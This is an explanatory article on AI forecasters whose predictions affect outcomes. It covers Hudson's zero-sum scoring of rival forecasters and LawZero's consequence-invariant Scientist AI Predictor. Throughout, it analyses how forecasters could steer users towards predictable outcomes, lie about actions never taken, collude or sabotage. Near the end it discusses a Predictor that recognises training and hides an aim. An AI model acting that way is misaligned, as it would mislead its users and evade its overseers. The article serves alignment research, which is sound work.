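Developers also tune general chat models on people's ratings of their answers, and this may shape the forecasters built on top of them. An answer rated this way can always affect its reward through the world, because the reader is part of the world and the rating depends on the reader's reaction. The rating may not depend on the forecast event at all. Someone who owns shares in a firm, for example, might prefer to hear that it will survive and rate that forecast highly straight away. Such ratings reward welcome forecasts, whether or not they are self-fulfilling. If users rate answers only after the outcome, the model can have an incentive to give welcome forecasts and another to give self-fulfilling ones.

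#### Tournaments

Live tournaments influence which systems stay in use, though they don't adjust a model's parameters. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) runs a leaderboard of AI models and offers $175,000 a year in prizes for forecasting bots. It says that nobody can train on the benchmark directly, since the answers don't exist yet. Developers can still keep the version with the best record, and customers can choose the winner. This makes a tournament an outer loop like the one that led Krueger and colleagues' learners to cooperate.

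Selection through tournaments is very slow, since the Metaculus Cup takes about four months. Its questions have included the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, which a bot's forecast is unlikely to affect. For now, tournaments probably create negligible selection pressure towards steering outcomes. The pressure would be stronger among forecasters that sell to people who can act on the answers, such as a hedge fund's traders or a company's board.

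### How good the forecasters had become by late 2026

People have more reason to act on a forecast if the forecaster is usually right, and AI forecasters improved quickly during 2026. In February, Metaculus said that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winning AI's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told Hindustan Times that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

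The cup doesn't prove that AI forecasts better than the best people, because the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's top forecasters and the questions covered only a few months. Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, treats such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

Cost and speed may matter as much as accuracy. A forecast from a team of the best human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its industry. If many institutions consult a few similar systems, their reactions could become correlated, as He believes small investors' trades already have.

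AI forecasters are weaker on conditional questions, which are about what will happen if something else happens first. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at such questions than at ordinary ones. Experts there thought the systems had improved since but were still behind the best human forecasters.

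This weakness limits both counterfactual oracles and deliberate steering, because both depend on answering conditional questions. A counterfactual oracle has to predict what will happen if nobody reads its forecast, and a system that deliberately steers has to predict what will happen if it announces 80% rather than 20%. Getting better at such questions would make the counterfactual oracle, the safer design, more useful, but it would also make deliberate steering easier.

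### What would count as steering

Nobody appears to have shown that a deployed forecaster chooses its answers for their effects. The studies of influence couldn't have shown this, because they measured the effects of changes that the systems themselves didn't make. The browser extension rearranged the search results, Westwood and colleagues drew their probabilities at random, and the outages made ChatGPT unavailable regardless of what it would have answered.

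One possible test is to ask a forecaster the same question twice, telling it once that its answer will be published and once that nobody will read it. Different answers wouldn't be enough to show steering, since an honest forecaster should also account for how readers will react. In the bank-run example, a forecaster could honestly change its unread forecast to 10% or 90% for publication, but a published forecast of 100% would be a suspicious exaggeration.

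To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know the reaction function, which they can rarely observe in the real world. The Forecasting Research Institute already tests causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. Researchers could also replay a saved position many times, showing the players different forecasts, and measure how often each forecast comes true. They could then check which forecast the system tends to give.

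## Two forecasters scored against each other

A person making a decision could ask an oracle what would happen under each action they are considering, rather than what will happen, and then choose the best action. Each conditional forecast takes the action as given, so it can't come true by changing what the person does. A counterfactual oracle answers one such question, about what would happen if people ignored it.

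Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast is correct, because any figure above 70% triggers the extra care, which lowers the chance to 20%, and any figure of 70% or lower leaves it at 90%. A forecaster gets the best expected score by predicting exactly 70%, the highest figure that doesn't trigger the care.

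If the doctors asked for conditional forecasts, an honest forecaster would give a 90% chance of death without extra care and 20% with it, and the doctors would provide the care. But a forecaster that maximises its score would claim that extra care raises the chance of death above 90%. The doctors would then withhold it, and the forecaster would score better, because a 90% chance is easier to predict than a 20% chance. Hudson proposes removing this incentive by asking two forecasters and scoring them against each other.

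### A lie that nobody can check

Suppose a lender asks an oracle how likely a struggling firm is to survive with a loan and without one. The true chances are 50% with the loan and 20% without it. The lender wants the firm to survive, so it picks whichever action has the higher forecast. The developers score the oracle with the logarithmic rule, and can grade only the forecast for the action the lender takes.

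| Oracle's strategy | Forecast with the loan | Forecast without it | Lender's decision | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 20% | Lends | ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 |
| Understates the loan's effect | 10% | 20% | Refuses | 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8 ≈ −0.50 |

The lie raises the oracle's expected score by 0.19 and cuts the firm's chance of survival from 50% to 20%. Nobody can catch it, because the false forecast is about a loan that the lender never makes. The forecast that the developers grade is accurate, since across many such firms, 20% would survive without a loan, as the oracle predicted.

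The oracle gains because the firm's fate is easier to predict without the loan. If the loan gave the firm a 90% chance of survival, an honest oracle would expect a score of −0.33 and would have no reason to lie.

In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Othman and Sandholm proved that if the user always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that a single forecaster will be honest about the best action. A symmetric rule is one that treats all outcomes alike. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) explains in general terms that ordinary scoring fails here because the advice changes which outcome anyone gets to observe.

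An asymmetric rule can work. Under the exponential rule from the bank-run example, an oracle asked about survival would favour the loan. But the developers then have to build in a judgement about which outcomes are better, which gets harder as the number of possible outcomes grows.

### Testing every action at random

A similar problem affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed as a way of making decisions by betting. Traders forecast the result of each possible action, the decision-maker picks the action with the best forecast, and the market cancels all bets on the others.

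*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who uses a decision market to choose which of two software developers to hire. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80% chance. One trader thinks A's chance is really 70% and agrees with the market about B. Traders earn money by improving the forecast for the developer who is hired, so if this trader is honest, the manager hires B and the trader earns nothing. If the trader instead raises A's forecast to 70% and pushes B's below that, the manager hires A and the trader profits from having corrected A's forecast. The trader therefore has an incentive to favour the action that the market has misjudged, whether or not it is the more predictable one.

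Their remedy is for the decision-maker to choose at random, giving every action some chance, and to divide the score by the probability of the action taken. Let *d*_a be the probability of action *a*, and *S*_a the expected score of the forecast for that action. The forecaster's expected score is then

Σ *d*_a × (*S*_a / *d*_a) = Σ *S*_a.

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them. Suppose the lender follows the better forecast 99% of the time and does the opposite 1% of the time. An honest oracle has an expected score of −0.69 − 0.50 = −1.19. An oracle that claims a 10% chance of survival with the loan has an expected score of −1.20 − 0.50 = −1.70, because the lender will occasionally make the loan and discover that the forecast was wrong.

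The drawback is that the decision-maker must sometimes take an action that everyone expects to be worse. Chen and colleagues prove that the market can't reward honesty about every action otherwise, since no score can distinguish between two beliefs about an action that nobody ever takes. A lender might accept an occasional bad decision, but Hudson points out that people often can't commit to a sufficiently bad action just because a random draw selected it.

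Making the bad actions very rare creates other problems. If the lender does the opposite of what the forecasts suggest only 0.01% of the time, the developers have to multiply the score by 10,000 when it does so. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that small probabilities make rewards highly variable and expose the decision-maker to large losses in the worst case. For an AI system, they also increase the training data needed.

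### Paying the forecaster in shares

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) consider a forecaster that recommends an action and receives a share of whatever the user gains from it. Suppose the lender values the firm's survival at 1 and its failure at 0, and gives the oracle a 10% share. Recommending the loan is then worth 0.05 to the oracle and recommending refusal is worth 0.02, so it recommends the loan.

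The lender can also find out how good the oracle expects the loan to be by selling the oracle shares at a gradually rising price. The oracle keeps buying until the price reaches 0.5, which is what it thinks a full share is worth.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, with a single forecaster, any rule that always encourages the best recommendation can reward honesty about that action's expected value, but not about other details, such as the probability of a particular outcome. Rewarding honesty about those details would favour predictable actions. In their example, the best action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, while a bad action always leads to the same bad outcome. With ten possible outcomes and a quadratic score that has a maximum of 1, an honest forecaster would expect a score of 0.1 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one.

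This method deliberately gives the oracle an incentive to influence the world, and relies on the user's measure of success to make that influence beneficial. Hudson objects that this measure is often hard to specify, and that the outcome may change the user's values or ability to report them honestly. An oracle that receives more when the lender reports being satisfied could gain by misleading the lender about the outcome.

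An advantage of shares, though, is that the user has to judge only the outcome that actually happened. To choose between conditional forecasts, the user has to compare whole distributions of possible outcomes in advance, which may be harder and gives a forecaster more room to make a bad option look attractive.

### Making the gain cancel out

Hudson's rule doesn't require the developers to specify what the user values. With two forecasters, the score of the first is

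*S*₁ = *s*(*p*₁, *q*) − *s*(*p*₂, *q*),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their forecasts for the action taken, *q* is the true probability, and *s* is an ordinary strictly proper score. The second forecaster's score is the same difference with the sign reversed, so the two always add up to zero. With more forecasters, each one's score is its own ordinary score minus the average of the others'.

The user also needs a rule for when the forecasters disagree. In the main version, the user is optimistic and believes whichever forecast makes an action look better. The following table applies this rule to the loan, listing each forecaster's figures for survival with the loan, then without it.

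| Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Lender's decision | Score of forecaster 1 | Score of forecaster 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 20% | 50%, 20% | Lends | 0 | 0 |
| 10%, 20% | 50%, 20% | Lends | −0.51 | 0.51 |
| 10%, 20% | 10%, 20% | Refuses | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 20% | Refuses | −0.33 | 0.33 |

If both forecasters understate the loan's effect, the lender refuses and the firm's fate becomes easier to predict. Each forecaster's ordinary score rises from −0.69 to −0.50, but so does its rival's, and subtracting one score from the other cancels the gain. The lie is also unstable, because either forecaster could gain 0.51 by telling the truth about the loan.

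A forecaster can still change the lender's decision on its own by claiming that the firm has a 60% chance without the loan, but the lender then tests that claim and the honest rival wins. Neither forecaster has an incentive to make the world less predictable, since this would lower both ordinary scores equally.

### What the theorems prove

Hudson's main theorem assumes at least two forecasters, who all know the true probabilities, and an optimistic user. Honesty about every action is then an equilibrium, which means that no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the user takes the best action and all the forecasters are honest about it. Hudson's proof has three steps:

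1. An honest forecaster never expects less than zero, because no rival can do better than the truth on average. Since the scores add up to zero, every forecaster must expect exactly zero in equilibrium.
2. Suppose the user takes a bad action because somebody made it look better than the best action really is. Another forecaster could tell the truth about the bad action without changing the user's choice, and would then expect more than zero. This can't be an equilibrium.
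3. Suppose somebody understates the best action. Another forecaster could tell the truth about it, the optimistic user would take it, and the honest forecaster would again expect more than zero. This can't be an equilibrium either.

An optimistic user ignores half of the forecasts whenever two forecasters disagree, and may find it hard to keep doing so. Hudson therefore also considers a user who averages them. With two forecasters, the result still holds for any user who maximises expected utility. For example, suppose the firm's chance without the loan were 40%, and forecaster 1 gave it only 10% with the loan. If forecaster 2 honestly reported 50%, the average would be 30% and the lender would refuse. But forecaster 2 could raise the average to 42.5% by reporting 75% instead. The lender would then make the loan, and forecaster 2 would expect to score about 0.37.

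Averaging can fail with more than two forecasters. If five all gave the firm a 1% chance with the loan, none could raise the average enough on its own, so the lie could persist. The simplest solution is to use only two.

Forecasts for the actions not taken are less reliable, because they don't affect the score. Nobody gains by lying about them, and a rival can punish a very large lie by getting the user to take that action. In the original loan example, where the lender is optimistic, the true chance of survival without the loan is 20%, but the forecast could be anywhere from about 4% to 50% before a rival would gain by doing this. Under the quadratic rule, the forecast could be as low as zero.

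Users who need accurate forecasts for several actions can choose among those actions at random. Unlike in a decision market, they can leave out any action they would never take.

Hudson also proves that zero-sum scoring is the only symmetric method that can work whatever the user prefers. The rule may include an extra term that depends on the other forecasters' reports, but it must subtract the average of their scores. If a rule let forecasters score higher under some actions than others, they could gain by steering users who preferred a different action. The theorem doesn't cover paying in shares, because that method isn't symmetric. Developers are therefore unlikely to create this incentive for honesty by accident.

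The user also has to describe the actions precisely. If "lend" doesn't specify the size or terms of the loan, a forecast can still influence those. Specifying everything could produce thousands of options, but Hudson shows that the user can divide them into two groups, ask for forecasts about choosing from each group, keep the better group, and repeat. This takes ten comparisons for 1,024 options, and the forecasters still have an incentive to be honest at every step.

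### Training simulated forecasters

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network determined the true probabilities of the outcomes. A simulated user with random preferences was more likely to choose actions that looked good based on the forecasts, but had some chance of choosing any action.

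Hudson deliberately included the forecast's effect on the user's choice in the gradient, so that training rewarded a model for steering the user towards predictable actions. The first test compared three methods:

- Ordinary scoring, with no rival.
- Zero-sum scoring against an identical copy of the model.
- Zero-sum scoring between two slightly different forecasts from the same model, produced by randomly switching off parts of the network.

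Under ordinary scoring, the model became the most accurate about the actions the user took. Its accuracy across all actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With either zero-sum method, both kinds of accuracy rose and the user's results kept improving. The differences from ordinary scoring were statistically significant.

Hudson explains that steering under ordinary scoring reinforces itself. The less accurate a forecast for an action is, the more the model gains by discouraging the user from taking that action, so training has fewer chances to correct the forecast.

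A second test started with models that had already learned to steer. Training against an identical copy reduced the steering about as much as removing the reward for it. Using two slightly different forecasts reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward did, and gave the user better results. These differences were also statistically significant.

The algebra nearly guarantees the result with identical copies, because their scores cancel whatever action the user takes, so the part of the gradient that rewards steering disappears. The result with different forecasts is more informative, since disagreement could have brought the incentive back. It also held when Hudson switched to averaging, used the quadratic score, added more forecasters, or let the user choose only among above-average actions. But the steering in these models came from a gradient that the experimenter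 had put there, so the tests provide little evidence about a model that works out how to steer by reasoning about its readers.

### When the forecasters know different things

The theorems assume all forecasters have the same beliefs. Suppose instead that forecaster 2 has no information and answers 50% to every question. Its logarithmic score is always −0.69, so subtracting it from forecaster 1's score only adds a constant.

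With the original probabilities and a lender who averages the two forecasts, forecaster 1 expects to score zero if it is honest, because the lender makes the loan. If it instead gives the firm a 10% chance with the loan, the average forecast is 30% with the loan and 35% without it, so the lender refuses. Forecaster 1 then expects to score 0.19, the same amount a lone forecaster gained by lying.

A better-informed rival reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Each forecaster still gains by steering the user towards actions where it has the largest advantage over the other, like the trader who wanted the manager to hire A.

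The obvious reply is to use two copies of one model and give them the same information. Models of similar ability might also have such similar beliefs that steering would gain them very little, though this is less convincing for very capable systems, which might exploit small advantages. Another idea is to let the forecasters see each other's answers and revise their own until they agree, but a forecaster might then mislead its rival in an early round to score better later.

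*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) finds conditions under which experts have a strict incentive to be honest even though the lender never chooses at random. The experts have private information and report at the same time, so none of them knows what the others will say, and each thinks any decision is still possible. Two copies of one model could probably predict each other too well for this to work.

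If two experts split the task, they don't need to have equal beliefs. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, an expert who knows the best action recommends it and is paid in proportion to the user's gain, while a second expert predicts the result and gets a quadratic score. The second expert can't change the decision, so it has no reason to lie. But the user again has to say how much each outcome is worth.

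### Collusion and sabotage

If the two forecasters are copies of each other, each has to treat the other's answer as fixed when choosing its own. If it assumes that the other will always give the same answer, it expects a score of zero whatever it says and has no incentive to be accurate.

Two forecasters can't both gain by colluding if they care only about their scores, because one's gain is the other's loss. They could collude if training gave them some other goal in common, such as keeping the firm from getting a loan. Training should discourage this, since either forecaster would score better by breaking the agreement. Collusion that happened only rarely, or only after training, would be harder to prevent.

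Zero-sum scoring also makes sabotage more attractive if a forecaster can do more than forecast. Suppose forecaster 1 gives the firm a 5% chance of surviving with the loan, forecaster 2 gives it 50%, and the lender makes the loan. If forecaster 1 can then ruin the firm, doing so lets it outscore forecaster 2 by a wide margin. Each part of Demski's Predict-O-Matic had the same incentive to cause events that only it had foreseen.

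An oracle that can only answer questions has fewer opportunities for this, but it may have some. If the firm's suppliers consult the same oracle the next day, its answers to them could help bring about the failure it predicted to the lender. Developers would need to make sure that a forecaster's other answers couldn't affect the events they score it on.

### Public forecasts and ordinary training

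Conditional forecasts work best for one decision-maker who keeps them private. A newspaper that publishes the chance of a bank run can't ask for a forecast for every combination of choices that thousands of depositors might make.

Zero-sum scoring can still make the newspaper's forecast accurate. Suppose the paper publishes one forecaster's answer, and a rival reads it before submitting a secret forecast. If the published figure is 100%, the true chance becomes 94.6%, so the rival submits 94.6% and wins. The first forecaster can avoid losing only by publishing a fixed point, so it has no incentive to exaggerate. But its expected score is zero at each of the fixed points 10%, 60% and 90%, so the scoring gives it no reason to choose the one that is best for the bank.

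The method is also hard to fit into how developers train language models. Pre-training involves no decisions for the model to steer, so zero-sum scoring has nothing to correct. Developers could add zero-sum training afterwards, or mix practice decisions into pre-training. Having people make those decisions would probably cost too much, but simple AI programs could make them. The model might then learn to avoid steering only in situations that resemble the practice decisions. Hudson found no major change in the results when the simulated forecasters first trained on historical data, but those forecasters never had to apply what they learned to a different kind of decision.

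## The Scientist AI Predictor, trained without regard to the effects of its answers

A footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup could make sure a prediction about a match is correct by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses this example to explain how a system that only predicts could still have a reason to influence the world. The footballer can affect the result, and gains from a correct prediction however it comes true.

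The counterfactual oracle removes the first of these, because its answer can't affect the outcome in the runs that count towards its reward. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes a Scientist AI that removes the second. People read its answers, which may well change events, but the developers never use those events to train or select the system.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) first proposed the Scientist AI. Fornasiere and colleagues gave a non-technical overview in March 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) then formalized the proposal and argued mathematically that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system.

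### What the Predictor learns

The central component, called the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Given "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 5%.

Before training, the developers rewrite their data to separate facts from claims. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems stay as plain facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record of who said what. In Merton's parable, for example, the rumour about the bank would enter the data as "a depositor said on Tuesday that the bank was insolvent". That record is true even though the bank was sound, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the depositor was right. LawZero hopes the Predictor will learn to explain what people write without adopting their goals.

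The training target is a Bayesian posterior. This starts from a prior, which gives some probability to every causal explanation of the world that the system can express, and then reweights the explanations by how well they account for a fixed set of data. In symbols, the target for a statement *y* in context *x* is

*P*_n(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*_n),

where *P*₀ is the prior and *D*_n is the dataset of *n* records. The training loss is zero only if the Predictor's answers, written *Q*(*y* | *x*), match this target on every question.

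Once the developers have fixed the prior and the data, each question has one correct answer, which the Predictor's output can't change. Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest. They can be wrong if the data are poor, but they don't depend on what anyone will do after reading them.

### What consequence invariance forbids and allows

A training process has consequence invariance if no update or selection depends on the effects of the system's answers in the world. This forbids several common practices:

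- Rewarding or penalising the Predictor for what its answers brought about, as reinforcement learning on published forecasts does.
- Choosing between saved versions of the Predictor by how accurate they were after people started using them.
- Training the Predictor on the effects that somebody expects its answers to have, even if it never gives those answers.
- Adding the observed effects of its answers to the data for the same training run.

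The company in the earlier example, which published the forecasts of networks A and B and kept the more accurate one, would break the second rule. It could still compare the networks on old records, which neither network's forecasts affected.

Consequence invariance is stricter than myopia. A myopic oracle can still gain by bankrupting the firm its current question is about. Under consequence invariance, training never uses what happens to that firm after the oracle announces its answer.

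Developers may still train the Predictor to forecast the effects of an answer. Misjudging the effects of announcing an answer can raise its loss, but the effects themselves can't. A footballer trained this way could say how likely Brazil would be to lose if he played badly, without having any reason to play badly.

One way to follow the rules is to split the loss into two parts. The first trains the Predictor's explanations of the past on the recorded data. The second trains the Predictor to extend those explanations to the future, but the training program prevents this part of the loss from changing the explanations themselves. Otherwise, training could favour a false account of the past because of the forecasts it led to.

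### A definition that uses shuffled futures

Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. Imagine a complete list of possible futures, and a shuffle *σ* that swaps futures with one another while leaving the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet is a simple shuffle. A Predictor is consequence invariant if no shuffle changes its answers, so that *Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*σy* | *σx*). A training process *ν* is consequence invariant if shuffling the Predictor before and after an update leaves the update equally likely:

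*ν*(*σQ*_t | *σQ*_{t−1}) = *ν*(*Q*_t | *Q*_{t−1}).

A process that favoured Predictors for making the coin land heads would fail this test, because it would treat a Predictor and its shuffled twin differently.

One of the paper's examples shows how much the definition can rule out. A number moves up or down by one at each step. If the system announces a probability between 25% and 75% that the number will move up, that becomes the actual probability. The system could therefore bring the number to 5 while remaining accurate, by forecasting 75% whenever the number is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above.

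If the shuffle that swaps up and down doesn't affect a Predictor, the Predictor must lean down at 3 exactly as strongly as it leans up at −3. It therefore can't steer to 5, which would require leaning up at both 3 and −3. It could still steer to 0 by leaning down at 3 and up at −3, because 0 is its own mirror image.

The definition therefore protects only against goals that some shuffle would change. The right shuffle is obvious in the number example, but much less so for a bank whose depositors react more strongly to bad news than to good, since swapping "run" and "no run" would change the probabilities. Bengio and colleagues say that the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable shuffles exist, and that they haven't analysed this. They require the property only of the training process, because a half-trained Predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

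### If you announced *q*

A forecast of a bank run still has to allow for the forecast's own effect on depositors. The Predictor does this by answering a separate question for each probability *q* that the system might announce: if it announced *q*, how likely would a run be?

The wording matters because an announcement can also be evidence. Suppose the newspaper has usually announced 90% for banks that were already short of cash. A system that treated the announcement as evidence would infer from "90%" that this bank is short of cash too. The Predictor instead has to treat the announcement as an intervention, as if somebody had set the number from outside. An intervention can change what depositors do tomorrow but not how much cash the bank holds today. Bengio and colleagues write the intervention as do(·), the standard notation in causal modelling.

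A separate program, called the Scaffold, then looks for a *q* that satisfies

*q* = *Q*(run | do(announce *q*)).

This is the condition for a fixed point, applied to the Predictor's estimates. If the Predictor has learned the earlier bank-run function perfectly, the Scaffold finds the following:

| Announcement *q* | Estimated chance of a run if the system announces *q* | Does *q* stay true? |
|---|---|---|
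| 0% | 8.1% | No |
| 10% | 10% | Yes |
| 30% | 24.6% | No |
| 60% | 60% | Yes |
| 80% | 82.1% | No |
| 90% | 90% | Yes |
| 100% | 94.6% | No |

A score-maximising forecaster would announce 100%, but here that answer fails the test. The Scaffold still has to choose between 10%, 60% and 90%. Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit, auditable criteria, and one they allow is to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted chance of harm. Under that criterion, the Scaffold chooses 10% if its designers count a bank run as harm.

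The result is sensitive to errors in the Predictor. Suppose it overestimates the chance of a run by 6 percentage points after every announcement, capped at 100%. The estimated curve then lies above the diagonal everywhere below 100%, so 100% is the only announcement that seems to stay true. If the Scaffold released it, the real chance of a run would be 94.6%, so this modest error would do as much damage as the score-maximising forecaster, even though it doesn't come from any incentive to influence the outcome.

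Learning these estimates accurately is hard because nobody has made most of the announcements the Scaffold considers. Fornasiere and colleagues call it an open problem. The July paper suggests setting up small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It also assumes that whatever governs people's reactions in the future already operated in the past. That kind of assumption is reasonable for physics but riskier for depositors, who may react to a trusted AI forecaster in ways they never reacted to a newspaper columnist.

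Sometimes any answer would become false once announced. In that case, Bengio and colleagues let the Scaffold release the answer with the smallest error. In Hudson's intensive care example, only a forecast above 70% triggers extra care. A forecast of exactly 70% would be 20 points too low, while one just above 70% would be about 50 points too high. The Scaffold would therefore release the 70% forecast, as a score-maximising forecaster would, and the patient would get no extra care. The designers could avoid this by giving the predicted harm more weight than the size of the error, or the doctors could ask about each treatment separately.

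### Withholding an answer

Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold checks whether releasing it would raise the risk of a harmful event *H* that the designers have specified. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. It then estimates a 30% chance that giving the user this answer would lead to harm, so the Scaffold returns "no prediction".

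The check compares releasing the answer with staying silent. It uses log-odds, which are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*. The predicted increase in risk is

log-odds of *H* if the system releases *q* − log-odds of *H* if it releases nothing,

and the Scaffold withholds the answer if this reaches a threshold *α*. Suppose the bank would face a 15% chance of a run if the system said nothing, and *α* is 0.5. Announcing 10% lowers the log-odds of a run by 0.46, so it passes. Announcing 60% raises them by 2.14 and announcing 90% by 3.93, so the Scaffold would withhold either. It would also withhold the mistaken 100% forecast, which makes the check a useful second line of defence even though the same flawed Predictor supplies its estimates.

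The check wouldn't help the patient in intensive care. If the doctors give no extra care when they hear no forecast, the chance of death is 90% whether or not they hear the forecast of 70%. Announcing the forecast therefore adds no risk, and the Scaffold releases it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the check assumes silence is the cautious choice, and that situations where silence is dangerous need a different analysis.

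Silence can also be informative. Depositors who know that the system withholds frightening forecasts might take "no prediction" as a sign that their bank is in trouble. The Predictor could account for this effect, but the risk from silence would then be part of the baseline, and the check measures only the risk an answer adds to it.

Small risks can also add up. If each of 50 answers raises the log-odds of some disaster by 0.1, each is below a threshold of 0.5 and passes the check. But if the effects accumulate, the log-odds rise by 5, which raises a probability of 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, *A*_safe, on the increase over the whole period of use. They don't prove that the check on single answers keeps the system within this limit, but list it as a further condition that developers have to test or assume.

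### The safety bound

Even if nothing in training rewards harm, training could produce a harmful Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, with the check in place, would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than *A*_safe compared with a system that never answers. Their main theorem says that after any number of training steps *t*,

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

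*R*_shell measures how rare dangerous Predictors are before training. If we created an enormous number of Predictors with random parameters and sorted them into narrow bands by training loss, some fraction of each band would be dangerous. *R*_shell is the largest of these fractions.

*C*_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction of any band.

In an invented example, at most one in a billion random Predictors in any band is dangerous, and training multiplies this fraction by at most 1,000. The chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in a million. If training could multiply the fraction by a billion, the bound would be 100% and therefore useless.

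The proof is short. For each band the trained Predictor could fall in, its chance of being dangerous is at most *C*_bad times the original fraction for that band, and that fraction is at most *R*_shell. The average over the bands is therefore at most *C*_bad times *R*_shell. The difficult part is showing that both factors are small.

Bengio and colleagues assume that a finite *C*_bad exists. They argue informally that it should be small, because consequence invariance leaves no training signal towards harm. They also argue that *R*_shell should be small, because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. However, they say that nobody has yet established this formally for a specific scenario.

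In their example, a Predictor checks the messages of a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 users, the chatbot might need to get 100 dangerous messages past the Predictor for each user. If 1% of Predictors would make any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction of Predictors making all of them would be 10^−20,000.

That number depends almost entirely on the assumption that the mistakes are independent, which the paper partly acknowledges by calling it illustrative. A neural network's errors often have a common cause. If a single misunderstanding, such as treating a certain kind of flattery as harmless, produced all 10,000 mistakes, 1% of Predictors might make every one of them. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but with *R*_shell at 1% it would give very little reassurance.

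Bengio and colleagues make the same argument geometrically in the paper's appendix. Suppose a Predictor answers a million questions, 10,000 of which bear on the harm, and its errors form a vector that is equally likely to point in any direction in a million-dimensional space. On average, the harmful questions then account for 1% of the total squared error. By the appendix's formula, the chance that they account for even 2% is below 10^−849. This argument also depends on the errors being spread evenly, and Bengio and colleagues note that it weakens if the errors relevant to harm lie along directions in which the network can vary a lot without changing its loss.

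The bound also does little to rule out a run on a single bank, because it covers harms that need many errors or very large ones, and an ordinary mistake in one forecast can start one. The search for an answer that stays true and the check on releasing it protect the depositors instead. The bound is more relevant to harms such as a system gradually concentrating wealth in one company through thousands of slanted forecasts.

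A simpler result doesn't depend on the assumption about *C*_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the honest posterior, and using it then becomes as safe as using the posterior itself. But this result gives no assurance about a Predictor whose training stops early, as all training does in practice.

### Whether the Predictor could learn an aim anyway

As the earlier bankruptcy example showed, a network that picks whichever answer will be marked correct can score exactly as well on old records as an honest one. Under consequence invariance, training doesn't favor such a network, but it doesn't select against it either.

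Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network doesn't minimize their loss. The loss is zero only if the Predictor matches the honest posterior on every question, including questions about what would follow an announcement. They also require training to give enough weight to questions about harm. A network that shaded those answers to suit an aim would therefore have a higher loss.

This doesn't settle the matter, because developers can't look up the right answers. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, and there is no record of what follows an announcement that was never made. Training would have to catch the shaded answers by their inconsistency with the Predictor's other answers. Bengio and colleagues expect that a long campaign of deception would create many such inconsistencies. That seems plausible, but a few well-chosen deceptive answers seem less likely to create inconsistencies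 that training would catch.

*C*_bad could also be large even if training never rewards harm. The Predictor has to model people who plan and deceive, and training favours networks that do this well. If networks that model plans well also tend to acquire aims, training will produce more networks with aims as a side effect. Bengio and colleagues accept that such accidental correlations are possible, and suggest comparing Predictors with the same loss to see whether anything that training responds to, such as the size of the gradients, predicts which ones are dangerous.

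The paper also proposes a test of its claim that *R*_shell is small. Researchers would train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't confirm it, since the search might have missed them. Researchers couldn't estimate *R*_shell just by creating random networks, because a random network almost never has a loss as low as a trained one. The paper suggests methods from statistical physics for sampling the rare networks that do.

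Any such test gets harder if a system can tell when it is in training. Researchers at LawZero disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read a text, then asked which sentence the disturbance had affected. The models could tell easily, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances imitated dropout, a technique developers use only during training, so a model might be able to use it to recognize that it is being trained. A Predictor with a hidden aim could then answer honestly during training and dishonestly afterwards. The experiment used ordinary language models and didn't look for hidden aims, so it shows only that one of the abilities needed for such deception may already exist.

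### From one training run to the next

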